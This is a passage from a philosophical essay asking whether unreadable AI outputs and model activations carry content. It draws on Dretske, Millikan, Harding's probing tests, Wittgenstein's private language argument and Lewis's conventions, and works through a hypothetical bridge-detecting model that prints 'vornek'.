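In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske tried to allow for error. He suggested that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher corrects the learner until the state occurs only for the right things. If something else triggers it later, that is an error. Fodor objected that learning doesn't stop at a definite moment. He also argued that what would have triggered the state during the learning period matters. If a learner never saw a viaduct but would have called one a bridge, the state was already tied to bridges or viaducts, so applying it to a viaduct later would not be an error. Wu considers Dretske's account the most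 sustained attempt to explain representation in terms of information, but also thinks the learning period causes difficulty for it.

A model often has a clearer learning period than a child, because developers usually freeze its weights before release. This answers the objection about timing but not the one about viaducts. If the training photographs included no viaducts, nothing in training distinguished the two contents. If they included viaducts and the labels marked "vornek" as wrong for them, training did distinguish the contents, but only because the people who wrote the labels had already decided what counts as a bridge.

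Fodor's solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. If bridges stopped producing "vornek", viaducts would too, but bridges would still produce it if viaducts stopped. A researcher could test this by retraining the model until photographs of bridges no longer produce the word, checking whether photographs of viaducts still do, and then doing the reverse on a fresh copy of the model. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because retraining a model on one kind of photograph tends to change its responses to similar ones.

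The same problem arises for internal states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* considers a network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both matching, or both different). A simple algorithm describes the network almost perfectly, but one pair of different objects puts it into the state that normally goes with matching objects, and it gives the wrong answer. The network seems to misrepresent that pair, but only if we describe it with the simple algorithm. A second algorithm with this exception built in describes the network perfectly, and by that description the state is correct. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we therefore have to prefer the less accurate description. The paper suggests two possible reasons to prefer it: the simpler algorithm may be better for making predictions, or the larger system may treat the wrong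 answer as an error and tend to correct it.

Baker and colleagues show how researchers' assumptions can set a standard for misrepresentation. If we assume that faces matter more to an animal than face-like objects, a state that occurs in response to both misrepresents the objects as faces. Alternatively, we can count only the information that a linear decoder can extract. Even the best such decoder will make some mistakes, and we can call those misrepresentations. Either way, what counts as an error depends on an assumption that we can't get from recordings of the animal's neurons.

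### Wittgenstein's diary

Section 258 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a reason to doubt that the model could supply its own standard for when "vornek" is right. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. The diarist can't define "S" in words, and instead concentrates on the sensation to connect the sign with it. When the diarist writes "S" again on a later day, the only check on whether this is correct is whether the sensation seems the same. Whatever seems right then counts as right, so there is no difference between using the sign correctly and thinking that one has.

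*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that correctness depends on public criteria, which practices keep stable over time. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) emphasises use instead, and reads Wittgenstein as showing that a word for a purely private sensation could have no use in our language.

Checking again doesn't help the diarist. In section 265, Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. Similarly, running one photograph through a model 25 times shows what the model tends to print, but it doesn't independently check whether "vornek" is right, because every run comes from the same model.

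A model's activations can be inspected, unlike the diarist's sensation. Miller (2021), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Use Private Language?*, asks whether Wittgenstein's argument still applies. In Miller's version, language requires following rules, following a rule requires the possibility of error, and error is impossible in pure introspection. So if we know our inner life only by introspection, no language can exist entirely within it.

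Fodor believed that people think in an inner "language of thought", and he answered Wittgenstein with a dilemma. On a narrow definition of "private", we can know about inner life in ways other than introspection. On a broad one, computer languages are private too, and they are obviously possible. Miller thinks neural networks undermine this defence. To understand a deep network's states, we need to share a context with the network as well as track the physical changes behind those states, and a shared context makes error possible. Miller concludes that the language of AI is not private.

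The appeal to shared context matters because inspection alone would not be enough. If a scanner showed the same brain activity every time the diarist wrote "S", we would know that the diarist was consistent, but not what "S" was supposed to mean. Wittgenstein describes a more useful case in section 270, where the diarist discovers that the sensation comes with a rise in blood pressure, as measured by a gauge. The diarist can now use "S" to report a rise in blood pressure, and the gauge can show that a report is wrong. Claude's notes during its card puzzle are similar. If "+1" means that one space is free, it is wrong when all three are full, whether or not anybody reads it.

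*Language Models and the Private Language Argument* (Galli 2024, in a volume edited by Ball, Helliwell and Rossi) discusses a neural network whose designers thought it could answer Wittgenstein. Galli argues that the network fails to capture Wittgenstein's example of the beetle in the box. In the example, everyone has a box that only they can look into, and everyone calls what is inside a "beetle". People could go on using the word even if the boxes held different things, or nothing, so the contents play no part in the word's meaning. Galli concludes that the private language argument applies to deep-learning models too. This is compatible with Miller's conclusion, because the argument rules out only a language with no public standard.

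For agents that learn to communicate, reward could provide the standard. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) argues this about a code that two agents invented and people can't read, because the agents lose reward when they misunderstand each other. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) also argues that agents' invented signals have public criteria of correctness, because their communication is consistent and others can decode it. Reward gives the agents something the diarist lacks, a difference between success and failure that doesn't depend on how things seem to them. But it doesn't always determine what a signal means. In Kondylidis and colleagues' game, two agents could earn the full reward while using "x" in opposite ways.

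### What the word had to track

The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases the standard on a vehicle's history. Hearts exist today partly because they pumped blood for earlier animals, so a heart that stops pumping is failing at its job. A vehicle can likewise have a job and fail at it. On Millikan's account, a vehicle's content depends on its consumer, the system that acts on it. The arrangement survived because the consumer succeeded on past occasions by acting on the vehicle, and the content is the condition that had to hold on those occasions for it to succeed. Snapping at small dark things fed a frog's ancestors only when those things were food. The frog's state therefore represents food, and a snap at a lead pellet is a mistake.

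This helps explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding contrasts Millikan with Karen Neander, who gives more weight to the process that produces the state. In the frog, that process responds to small, dark, moving things, including pellets. Neander's followers usually deny that a state misrepresents if the process worked properly and only the surroundings were unhelpful.

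Shea holds that learning, as well as natural selection, can give a system functions, so his theory can apply to trained models. On his account, an internal state represents something only if it has a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and that relation helps the system perform a task.

Suppose the developers trained the photograph model together with the program that sends out crews, and rewarded both when the right crew went out. Suppose also that sending the road crew to a viaduct earned no reward in one version of the training and the full reward in another, but both versions produced the results in the table above. On a consumer-based theory, "vornek" means "bridge" in the first version, so the outputs for the 60 viaducts are mistakes. In the second, it means "bridge or viaduct", so those outputs are correct. A researcher could tell the two versions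 apart from the training records, but not by testing the finished models.

The records don't always determine which content is correct. If training included no viaducts, both contents fit every success, and anyone applying the theory has to judge which better explains those successes. Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, so if an automatic grader often mistakes viaducts for bridges, the content could also be "looks like a bridge to the grader", whatever the developers intended.

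As Harding points out, language models add a further difficulty because they go through several kinds of training with different goals. A word like "watchers" might have acquired one function when o3 learned to predict human text and another when it learned to earn rewards. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the weights, can give a state a function.

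A theory that bases content on history has strange consequences for things without a history. Philosophers discuss "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would not have settled content at first. The same would be true of a model whose random weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, even though the two would behave identically. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because its weights result from the original's training.

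Yetman objects instead that representation shouldn't depend on success. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Defenders of function-based accounts can reply that the map's content comes from how people normally use such maps. A model that developers retrain to give wrong answers is similar. To be wrong about bridges every time, it still needs a state that tracks bridges, so that state can keep its old content.

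### By-products of training

Surviving training isn't enough to give an output a function. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy whose holes let only the smallest balls through. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for their size, not their color. If o3's "marinade" is one of the accidental habits that 1a3orn calls spandrels, it has no content on a function-based theory, even if it's predictable.

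The messages in Lowe and colleagues' games would have no function either, since the other player's success didn't depend on them. The lettering in DALL-E 2's pictures may have acquired a function in training, but probably just the function of looking like writing, because nothing in training had to read "Vicootes" in a picture and respond to it as a word for vegetables.

Removing a word from a finished model's reasoning tests whether the model uses the word now. To find out whether the word had a function in training, developers could repeat the test on copies of the model saved while the word was becoming more common. If removing the word lowered those copies' reward, it was probably helping them earn it. Developers would also have to show that the word helped because of what it tracked, for example by moving it to problems where it didn't fit. A word that began as a by-product of training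 can also acquire a function later, if developers train another model to act on it.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding gives a test for each of the three criteria for representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The criteria apply to the whole pattern of activations a model produces across a task's inputs. Harding regards them as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition of representation.

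The test for *information* is a probe that predicts the property on held-out inputs. The probe's average loss L, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the true labels, sets a minimum for the mutual information:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Here Z represents the property and h represents the activations. If bridges and harbours are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about Z.

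To test *use*, the researcher alters the activations to make probes less certain about the property, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researcher has disturbed something else.

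The *misrepresentation* criterion requires only that an error is possible in principle. To test for an actual one, the researcher moves the activations towards the truth and checks whether the output improves. Let p be the true label, g a probe and a the alteration. The alteration must satisfy

D_KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D_KL(p ‖ g(h)).

In Harding's example, BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.2, the divergence from the true label is log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 2.32 bits. Altering BERT's activations to raise that probability to 0.9 reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, this supports the explanation. Researchers can approximate the alteration by adjusting the activations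 in small steps that reduce the probe's loss, with a penalty for changing the outputs of other probes.

### Where the misrepresentation test is weakest

The investigator supplies both the true label and the measure of better output that the test needs. Suppose the photograph model sends a road crew to a viaduct. If the task is to find bridges, the researcher moves the activations towards "not a bridge", the model no longer sends the crew and the score improves, so the state was wrong. If the task is to find bridges and viaducts, the state was already right. The test can detect an error once we have chosen a content, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. Harding accepts that the criteria give little guidance on how to settle on one content, and defines representation relative to a task that the investigator specifies.

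Almost any disturbance might also turn a wrong answer into a right one, as seems to have happened with many of the maths problems. This is more likely when there are only two possible answers. Researchers should therefore compare the effect of each correction with the effects of random changes of the same size.

Researchers also have difficulty leaving everything else unchanged when they alter a property in the activations. They can't train a probe for every property, and the model may use some properties that people have no concept for. The same activations can also carry information about several properties. When two properties can't be separated, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. The probes are also only stand-ins for the model's later layers, which may use the activations differently. Yetman adds that altering even a causally important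 state can leave the model's behaviour unchanged, because another part of the network may be sufficient to produce it.

Trying to avoid these problems by replacing the activations with those from another input means assuming part of what the test is supposed to establish. If a researcher copies the activations for "waltzes" from a sentence that BERT judges correctly, they assume that BERT represented the word correctly in that sentence.

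The board game Othello allows a better test because its rules determine which moves are legal. Yetman describes experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a model that had learned to predict moves from lists of earlier ones. They used a linear probe to read from the model's activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed one square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the altered state was wrong about the actual game, but the model used it to predict moves that fitted the altered board.

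However, the researchers had planted that error. To find one the model made itself, they could look for a game in which it predicts an illegal move and use the probe to find a square that its activations encode incorrectly. If correcting that square leads to a legal move, and correcting other squares doesn't, that would be strong evidence of misrepresentation. The standard for what counts as an error would come from the game the model trained on, rather than from a label chosen afterwards.

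### False states and false beliefs

A state can misrepresent a square on a board without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for belief: the states should usually be true, fit together coherently, work the same way across different subjects and guide the model's behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes.

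Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't establish belief, because a state could meet requirements like these and still be what philosophers call acceptance. For the purposes of a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour and has to be fairly coherent, but it changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same between contexts. A probe that has learned to label statements as true or false doesn't show whether the state it has found is belief or acceptance.

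A probe for truth may not be tracking truth. Yetman reports that such probes were 72% to 97% accurate on one set of statements, but that their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe might instead be tracking something like "widely believed by experts".

Friedman and Duede recommend observing a model across many contexts, with different prompts, tools and conversation histories, and using severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. In one study they discuss, researchers asked models for their views on subjects such as banning single-use plastics, and watched which utensils they chose. After the models read more about the subject or debated it, both their stated views and their choices often shifted. Friedman and Duede think this result is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

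Harding's tests also depend on behaviour, since they measure changes in the output, but only within one task. That may be enough to show that a state misrepresents something, but not that the model has a false belief. Behaviour can be ambiguous, so it makes sense to record activations while varying the context. Suppose the photograph model prints "vornek" for 60 of 100 blurred photographs, but for only 30 when the prompt includes a warning that sending a road crew for nothing is very expensive. A probe's estimate of whether each photograph shows a bridge stays the same. The printed word then looks more like acceptance, because it changed with the stakes, while the internal state is a better candidate for belief. If the probe's estimate had fallen too, the warning might have changed the internal state as well as the reply.

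## The objection that content depends on convention

Tests of use and error rest on the assumption that "vornek" could get its content from its causes, effects or history. People who think that words have content only by convention reject that assumption. A convention is, roughly, a regularity that members of a group follow because the others do, where another would have served as well. For example, English speakers say "bridge" and French speakers say "pont", and neither word suits bridges better.

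In one version of the objection, a sign has content only within a group that follows a convention for it. No group uses "vornek", so it has no content, no matter how reliably the model prints it. In the other version, a code does link strings to photographs, but it belongs to the investigator, who chose the distance measure, the clusters and the label "bridge". On this view, "vornek" is about bridges only in the way a cloud is about a horse when somebody sees a horse in it.

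### Lewis's definition

David Lewis, who devised the signalling games behind the experiments with invented signals, gave the standard account in *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems, in which people do best by fitting their choices together and have more than one good way to do so. Drivers can all keep right or all keep left. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention in a group if:

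1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that all follow some incompatible regularity instead, provided that at least all but one followed that one.

These facts must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions to the regularity.

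By this standard there is no convention for "vornek", even if a second program reads the word and sends out a road crew or a boat. Neither the model nor the program has any obvious expectations about the other, let alone knowledge of what the other knows. But the standard also rules out some human languages. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion taught that theirs was the only possible language. Their language fails the standard because they know of no alternative, yet it seems as conventional as ours.

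Ruth Millikan's account is even looser. For her, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce mainly because of precedent, and they may do so without thinking about it. A word that training happened to reinforce might qualify if only the model's earlier use of it favours it over other words. So whether "vornek" could be conventional depends on the account of convention, and it is more useful to ask what a convention does for a sign.

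### The signalling game

Lewis's signalling game shows this in a simple case. A sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses one of two acts. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't. Here the two states, a bridge and a harbour, are equally common. The signals are "vornek" and "salit", and the acts are sending the crew and sending the boat.

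The sender needs a signal for each state, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible rules for sending. There are also four rules for responding, which makes 16 pairs of strategies. The table gives the average payoff for each pair:

| Sender's rule | Crew for "vornek", boat for "salit" | Boat for "vornek", crew for "salit" | Always crew | Always boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vornek" for bridges, "salit" for harbours | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
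| "Salit" for bridges, "vornek" for harbours | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always "vornek" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always "salit" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only two pairs always succeed, and Lewis called these signalling systems. They are mirror images, so which one a sender and receiver end up with is arbitrary. But once one is in use, each signal carries one bit. In the top-left system, "vornek" raises the probability of a bridge from 0.5 to 1, and log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1.

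A signal can carry that bit without the convention. The sender's rule alone determines how the signal depends on the state, and in all eight pairs in the top two rows that dependence is perfect. But six of those pairs do no better than chance, and two of the six are wrong every time. The convention adds a match between the sender's rule and the receiver's. The messages in Lowe and colleagues' games lacked this match, since they carried information that the other player never used.

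The invented model's words carry 0.71 bits each, which is slightly too little for a signalling system. A program with the matching rule would still send the right crew 95% of the time.

### Arbitrary signs without an agreement

*Language, conventionality of* (Smith 1998) notes that because most words have their meanings arbitrarily, many people have supposed that convention, rather than causation, connects words with things, while others deny that language needs convention at all. Nearly all philosophers accept that the link between a word and its referent is arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that people ever agreed on it. Bertrand Russell pointed out that we can hardly imagine elders without speech holding a parliament to decide what to call a cow. Lewis designed his definition of convention to require no such meeting, but it still requires people with expectations and preferences.

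The philosopher Brian Skyrms did without those too. His book *Signals* (2010) applies Lewis's game to creatures as simple as bacteria, and one of the learning models he used requires only urns and balls. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one "vornek" ball and one "salit" ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one "crew" ball and one "boat" ball. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal named on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act named on it. Both put their balls back, and if the act suits the state, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

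After one success with "vornek" at a bridge, the chance of using "vornek" at the next bridge rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Early chance successes like this compound until the pair settles into one of the two signalling systems. Skyrms and colleagues proved in 2009 that this happens with probability 1 when the two states are equally common. When one state is much more common, the pair can get stuck without reaching a signalling system. If 90% of the photographs show bridges, always sending the crew already succeeds 90% of the time, so signalling which state holds would add little reinforcement.

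People may learn in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which small groups playing signalling games behaved much as a simple model of this general type predicts, though other experiments suggest that conscious reasoning plays a larger part.

The urns have no expectations and nobody has made an agreement, so the objection is mistaken if it is that arbitrary signs need one. If the objection is only that signs need a sender and a receiver with matching rules, the photograph model and the crew program can meet that requirement, particularly if developers trained them together. This weaker objection still applies when the researcher is the only one who ever reads "vornek".

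A critic can reply that the urns produce coordination but not meaning. Each signal in this game goes with exactly one state and one act, so nothing determines whether it means "there is a bridge" or "send the crew". Most human sentences aren't tied to a single act. People told that there is a bridge ahead may cross it, photograph it or do nothing. A researcher could begin to separate the two readings by adding a second receiver with a different job, such as counting bridges, and checking whether both receivers can use the same signal.

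Arbitrariness also comes in degrees. In 2021 the philosopher Cailin O'Connor proposed measuring it by how likely each solution was to emerge. To apply this, a developer could train the photograph model 100 times from different random weights. If "vornek" goes with bridges in 50 runs and with harbours in the other 50, the uncertainty about the outcome is one bit. If it goes with bridges in 99 runs, the uncertainty is 0.08 bits, and something must favour that pairing, perhaps pieces of real words for "bridge" like those in Millière's bird names. We can't tell from either figure whether the word has content. The checksum of a photograph of a bridge is about as arbitrary as a sign can be, since any of several algorithms would do, but it isn't about the bridge.

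### A convention with oneself

The objection also assumes that a convention needs at least two parties. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can have one. In one example, Kate often wakes at night and takes a pill but can't remember in the morning whether she did, so she starts turning the bottle upside down after taking one. This is the signalling game again, with the earlier Kate as sender and the later Kate as receiver. She could just as well have used an upright bottle to mean that she had taken the pill.

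Lewis considered such cases briefly in 1975, suggesting that we might think of the convention as holding among one man's different "time-slices", but he seems to have regarded this as unusual and not literally a convention. Andrei Marmor rejected the idea because people aren't ignorant of their own past behaviour in the way that they are ignorant of what others will do. *Convention for One* replies that people forget, and that turning a bottle over takes less effort than remembering.

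That reply may suit language models even better than people. When a model draws a token at random, the text is the only record later steps have of which token it drew. Claude's "{6♠ 9♥}+1" in the card puzzle therefore looks a lot like Kate's bottle, a mark made at one step for use at another. It doesn't matter that the notation borrows symbols people already use. Matthew, another character in the paper, writes "CER" for cereal on his shopping lists, which is based on English but is still his own convention.

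A drawback of this argument is that it makes the notion of convention very broad. If any arbitrary habit that helps a person's later self is a convention, then so is always using the front door of a chicken coop to keep the snow trodden down, another of the paper's examples. The paper accepts that some of its cases are borderline and that it can't refute someone who insists that conventions are social by definition. But that person could still grant that Kate learns something from her bottle. The bottle would then have content without a convention, so their definition wouldn't support the objection.

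### Codes chosen before and after the trials

The version of the objection about the investigator's code describes a real mistake. Suppose a model receives six photographs of bridges and six of harbours, and prints a different random string for each. The twelve strings can be sorted into a "bridge" group and a "harbour" group in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and one of these matches the photographs perfectly. An investigator who sorts the strings after seeing which photograph each came from can always find that one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that a rock goes through enough different states for someone to map them onto the steps of any simple program.

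Held-out trials guard against this, because a code fixed in advance can fail. The investigator first uses the list of strings to write a rule that also covers new strings, such as "strings containing *rn* come from bridges". They then show the model twelve new photographs and apply the rule to the strings it produces. If the strings are random and the rule sorts them half and half, the chance of at least eleven right answers is 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3%. A rule that gets eleven right very probably captures a regularity that existed before the investigator looked for it.

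An example in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) shows that a label alone does little to determine content. A program in a self-driving car blinks a red light when it detects a stop sign. A programmer then decides that the light will signal giraffes, but doesn't change the code. It is hard to believe that the stop sign detector has become a very bad giraffe detector. Similarly, if an investigator relabels "vornek" as "giraffe", the model still prints "vornek" for bridges, and the new label fails on the next set of photographs.

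The investigator can also avoid one of the choices at issue in the objection, how to cluster outputs into signs, by using the crew program's behaviour to set the clusters. If the program sends the crew for both "vornek" and "nekvor", they function as one sign for that program, even though "nekvor" is as far from "vornek" by edit distance as "salit" is.

This reply is incomplete because more than one rule fits any record, as predicates like "grue" show. The economist Robert Sugden argues that two players can therefore learn to coordinate from experience only if they already share a sense of which patterns to extend. An investigator and a model may not share that sense, and new trials will reveal the difference only for the kinds of input tested.

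Success on new trials doesn't show that the strings have content either, since checksums would pass the same trials, and no trial can show whether a string means "bridge" or "undetached bridge parts". So the investigator doesn't create the link between the strings and the photographs, but may well be the source of the word "bridge".

### Hattiangadi and Schoubye on missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that model outputs are meaningless because models lack the necessary intentions. They accept that conventions give expressions their standing meanings in a language, but hold that a speaker's intentions determine which of these meanings applies. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. Similarly, a speaker might say "A bat is stuck in the window" because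 she believes a flying mammal is stuck there. If it turns out to be a cricket bat, she has said something false, even if all her listeners assume she meant the cricket bat. Without such an intention, nothing selects one meaning. If a group adopted "vornek" as a word for bridges, that would answer the objection about missing users, but on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account the model's own "vornek" would still mean nothing.

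An implicit intention is enough, which they say a speaker has if her thought about the bat explains why she says the sentence, whether or not she could describe any of this. They deny that language models have even implicit intentions. They argue that a model splits text into tokens that often don't match words, and that "bat" gets the same vector in both senses. The model would also do the same kind of calculation if the numbers stood for proteins or the brain activity of a fish. Finally, training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

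The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of the computation. Later layers combine each token with its context, so the activations at "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. In the experiment where Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", an internal state helped determine what the model wrote later. That state has roughly the form of an implicit intention, though perhaps only an intention to write a certain word, not to tell anyone about rabbits.

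Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply more generally that any set of vectors, like any set of marks, has infinitely many possible interpretations. But the firing patterns of a speaker's neurons have many possible interpretations too. They take it for granted that her concepts have contents, so something must select one interpretation for her. We then need to know whether the same thing could select one for a model.

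They also imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so the meanings seem to make no difference to the model. This argument works for a model trained only on text, but not for one trained on captioned photographs. If "bridge" and "harbour" swapped meanings, the two words would also swap places in the captions, and the model would end up with different weights.

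They explain the appearance of meaning in readable outputs as pretence. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like an English sentence, we can't help reading it, and we treat it as if a speaker had written it. They call the result ersatz meaning and think that relying on it often gives us knowledge. "Vornek" doesn't have even ersatz meaning until somebody writes a dictionary for it. On their view, the dictionary might be very useful, but the objection about the investigator's code would be correct.

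### Lederman and Mahowald on inherited meaning

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore how a model's outputs could have meaning even if the model has no intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the copier intends nothing, because a person wrote the words it copies. They call this derivative meaning.

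Copying single words isn't enough to make a sentence meaningful. A program that draws words at random from human texts will occasionally print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by accident. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models do better because they are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible, meaning that somebody could understand it by the conventions of its language. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on. The new sentences it produces can therefore inherit meaning from the sentences in its training text.

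Most unreadable outputs can't inherit meaning from human usage this way. If "vornek" isn't in the training data, it has no earlier use to inherit a meaning from. A model that reliably answered questions about Shakespeare with gibberish would, they say, give some evidence that it lacks the required sensitivity. O3's "watchers" could inherit a meaning, since people use the word, but it would be the ordinary one. If the word acquired a special sense in training, that sense would need another source.

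Lederman and Mahowald find a similar gap in readable text. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and give some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before.

They look for a human source of this reference and find none that works in every case:

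- Training on human feedback seems unnecessary, since models without it can probably do the task too.
- The creators' purposes don't explain it either, because the same model could have been built just to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user needn't have intended anything, since the prompt could have come from a random generator.
- Readers' interpretations allow too much. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, we could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

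One solution is that the model does have intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, meaning that it is easy to use and yields accurate predictions in many different circumstances. Lederman and Mahowald don't endorse this view, but they think it would give some support for ascribing these states to language models, without implying that the models are conscious.

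The evidence so far wouldn't be enough to ascribe content to "vornek". The hypothesis that the model prints "vornek" when it sees arches predicts the results as well as the hypothesis that it wants to tell the program about a bridge, and is simpler. The second hypothesis would be justified if the model also repeated the word when the program sent the boat by mistake, or stopped printing it when nothing was there to read it. "Vornek" also lacks the readable sentences that accompany an invented name like "Marion Starlight" and show whom it refers to.

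The frog's croak isn't the English word "rain", but it may still carry a warning that other frogs act on. An argument that "vornek" isn't a word in a language doesn't rule out that it works as a signal in a similar way.

### Cappelen and Dever on facts outside the system

Semantic externalists hold that what a word refers to depends at least partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Someone who has heard of the mathematician Peano only from an unreliable website, and believes something false about him, can still use "Peano" to refer to him because the name's history leads back to him. Cappelen and Dever extend this approach to AI systems. They think existing versions of externalism are tailored to human beings, and a suitably general version requires neither intentions nor an understanding of the code. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, one of Cappelen and Dever's principles is that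 a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training.

This position is the most favourable to ascribing content to unreadable outputs. If the training information connected with "vornek" came mainly from bridges, the word could denote bridges even though no one could read it. An investigator would study the training data as much as the finished model to find out what the word denotes.

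Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a source can be dominant just because it is common in the training data. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but if most of the text using that name concerns a famous boxer, then under this principle an output giving another Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. Similarly, if most bridges in the training photographs had arches, the dominant source might be arches. They add that effects don't generally represent their causes, so the principle needs an account of which ones do.

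Cappelen and Dever don't claim to have refuted people who see no content here. Their book includes a dialogue with Alfred, a sceptic who builds AI systems and compares them to hammers. When a pedestrian detector beeps, he cares only that the car swerves. By his standards, if "vornek" gets the crew to the bridge, there is nothing more to ask. The philosopher replies that we could also treat people as obstacles to steer around, but we would lose something by doing so. Alfred ends up agreeing that talk of content may be no more dispensable for AI systems than for people, which still leaves it optional for both.

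### Davidson on communication without convention

Donald Davidson argued against the premise that communication depends on convention. His "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986) takes its title from a Sheridan play in which Mrs Malaprop says this when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her listeners understand her, even though no convention makes "epitaphs" mean "epithets".

Davidson explained this with two theories that a listener may hold about a speaker's words. The prior theory is how the listener is prepared in advance to interpret them, and the passing theory is how the listener actually interprets them on this occasion. Communication succeeds if the listener's passing theory is the one the speaker intends the listener to use. The two people needn't have shared it beforehand, and they may never use it again.

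If he is right, it doesn't matter that no group has an established use for "vornek". Repeated trials could then also miss meaning, because a model that used a string once, for one reader who understood it, would show no regularity to detect.

But Davidson's view doesn't make it easier for "vornek" to mean something, because it requires a speaker to intend a particular interpretation and have some reason to expect the listener to find it. He also thought language required at least two creatures that respond to each other and to a shared world. A photograph model that never learns what the crew program did with its word isn't responding to the program. The two models that treated the alien Veyru come closer to meeting this requirement, since they dealt with the same symptoms and discussed earlier rounds, though Davidson would also have wanted evidence that they had beliefs.

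### Whether the objection reaches internal states

Nobody utters an activation pattern to anyone, so it would be strange if the pattern needed a convention the way a word does. Convention also arguably can't be the source of all content. Lewis defines convention partly by what people expect and prefer, and those expectations are already about something, since they concern what other people will do. If an expectation needed a convention to have its content, that convention would need earlier expectations, and no convention could begin. Some internal states must therefore have content without a convention.

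This shows only that the general principle is false, not that any state of a model has content. We need a positive account to show that, such as one based on function. The other positions on output meaning differ in what they imply about internal states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply their doubts directly to the vectors, so their argument applies to internal states too. The inherited-meaning view is about text and has no obvious application to activations, while interpretationism ascribes beliefs to a whole system without requiring a separate state for each belief.

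Cappelen and Dever raise the question with the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She points to one neuron in the middle of the network, which has produced the number 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank answers that it means nothing alone and that only the whole network assesses her. Her scepticism is reasonable, since the bank hasn't explained how meaningless steps add up to a meaningful score. But the bank may be right about that neuron, because trained networks often spread information across many neurons.

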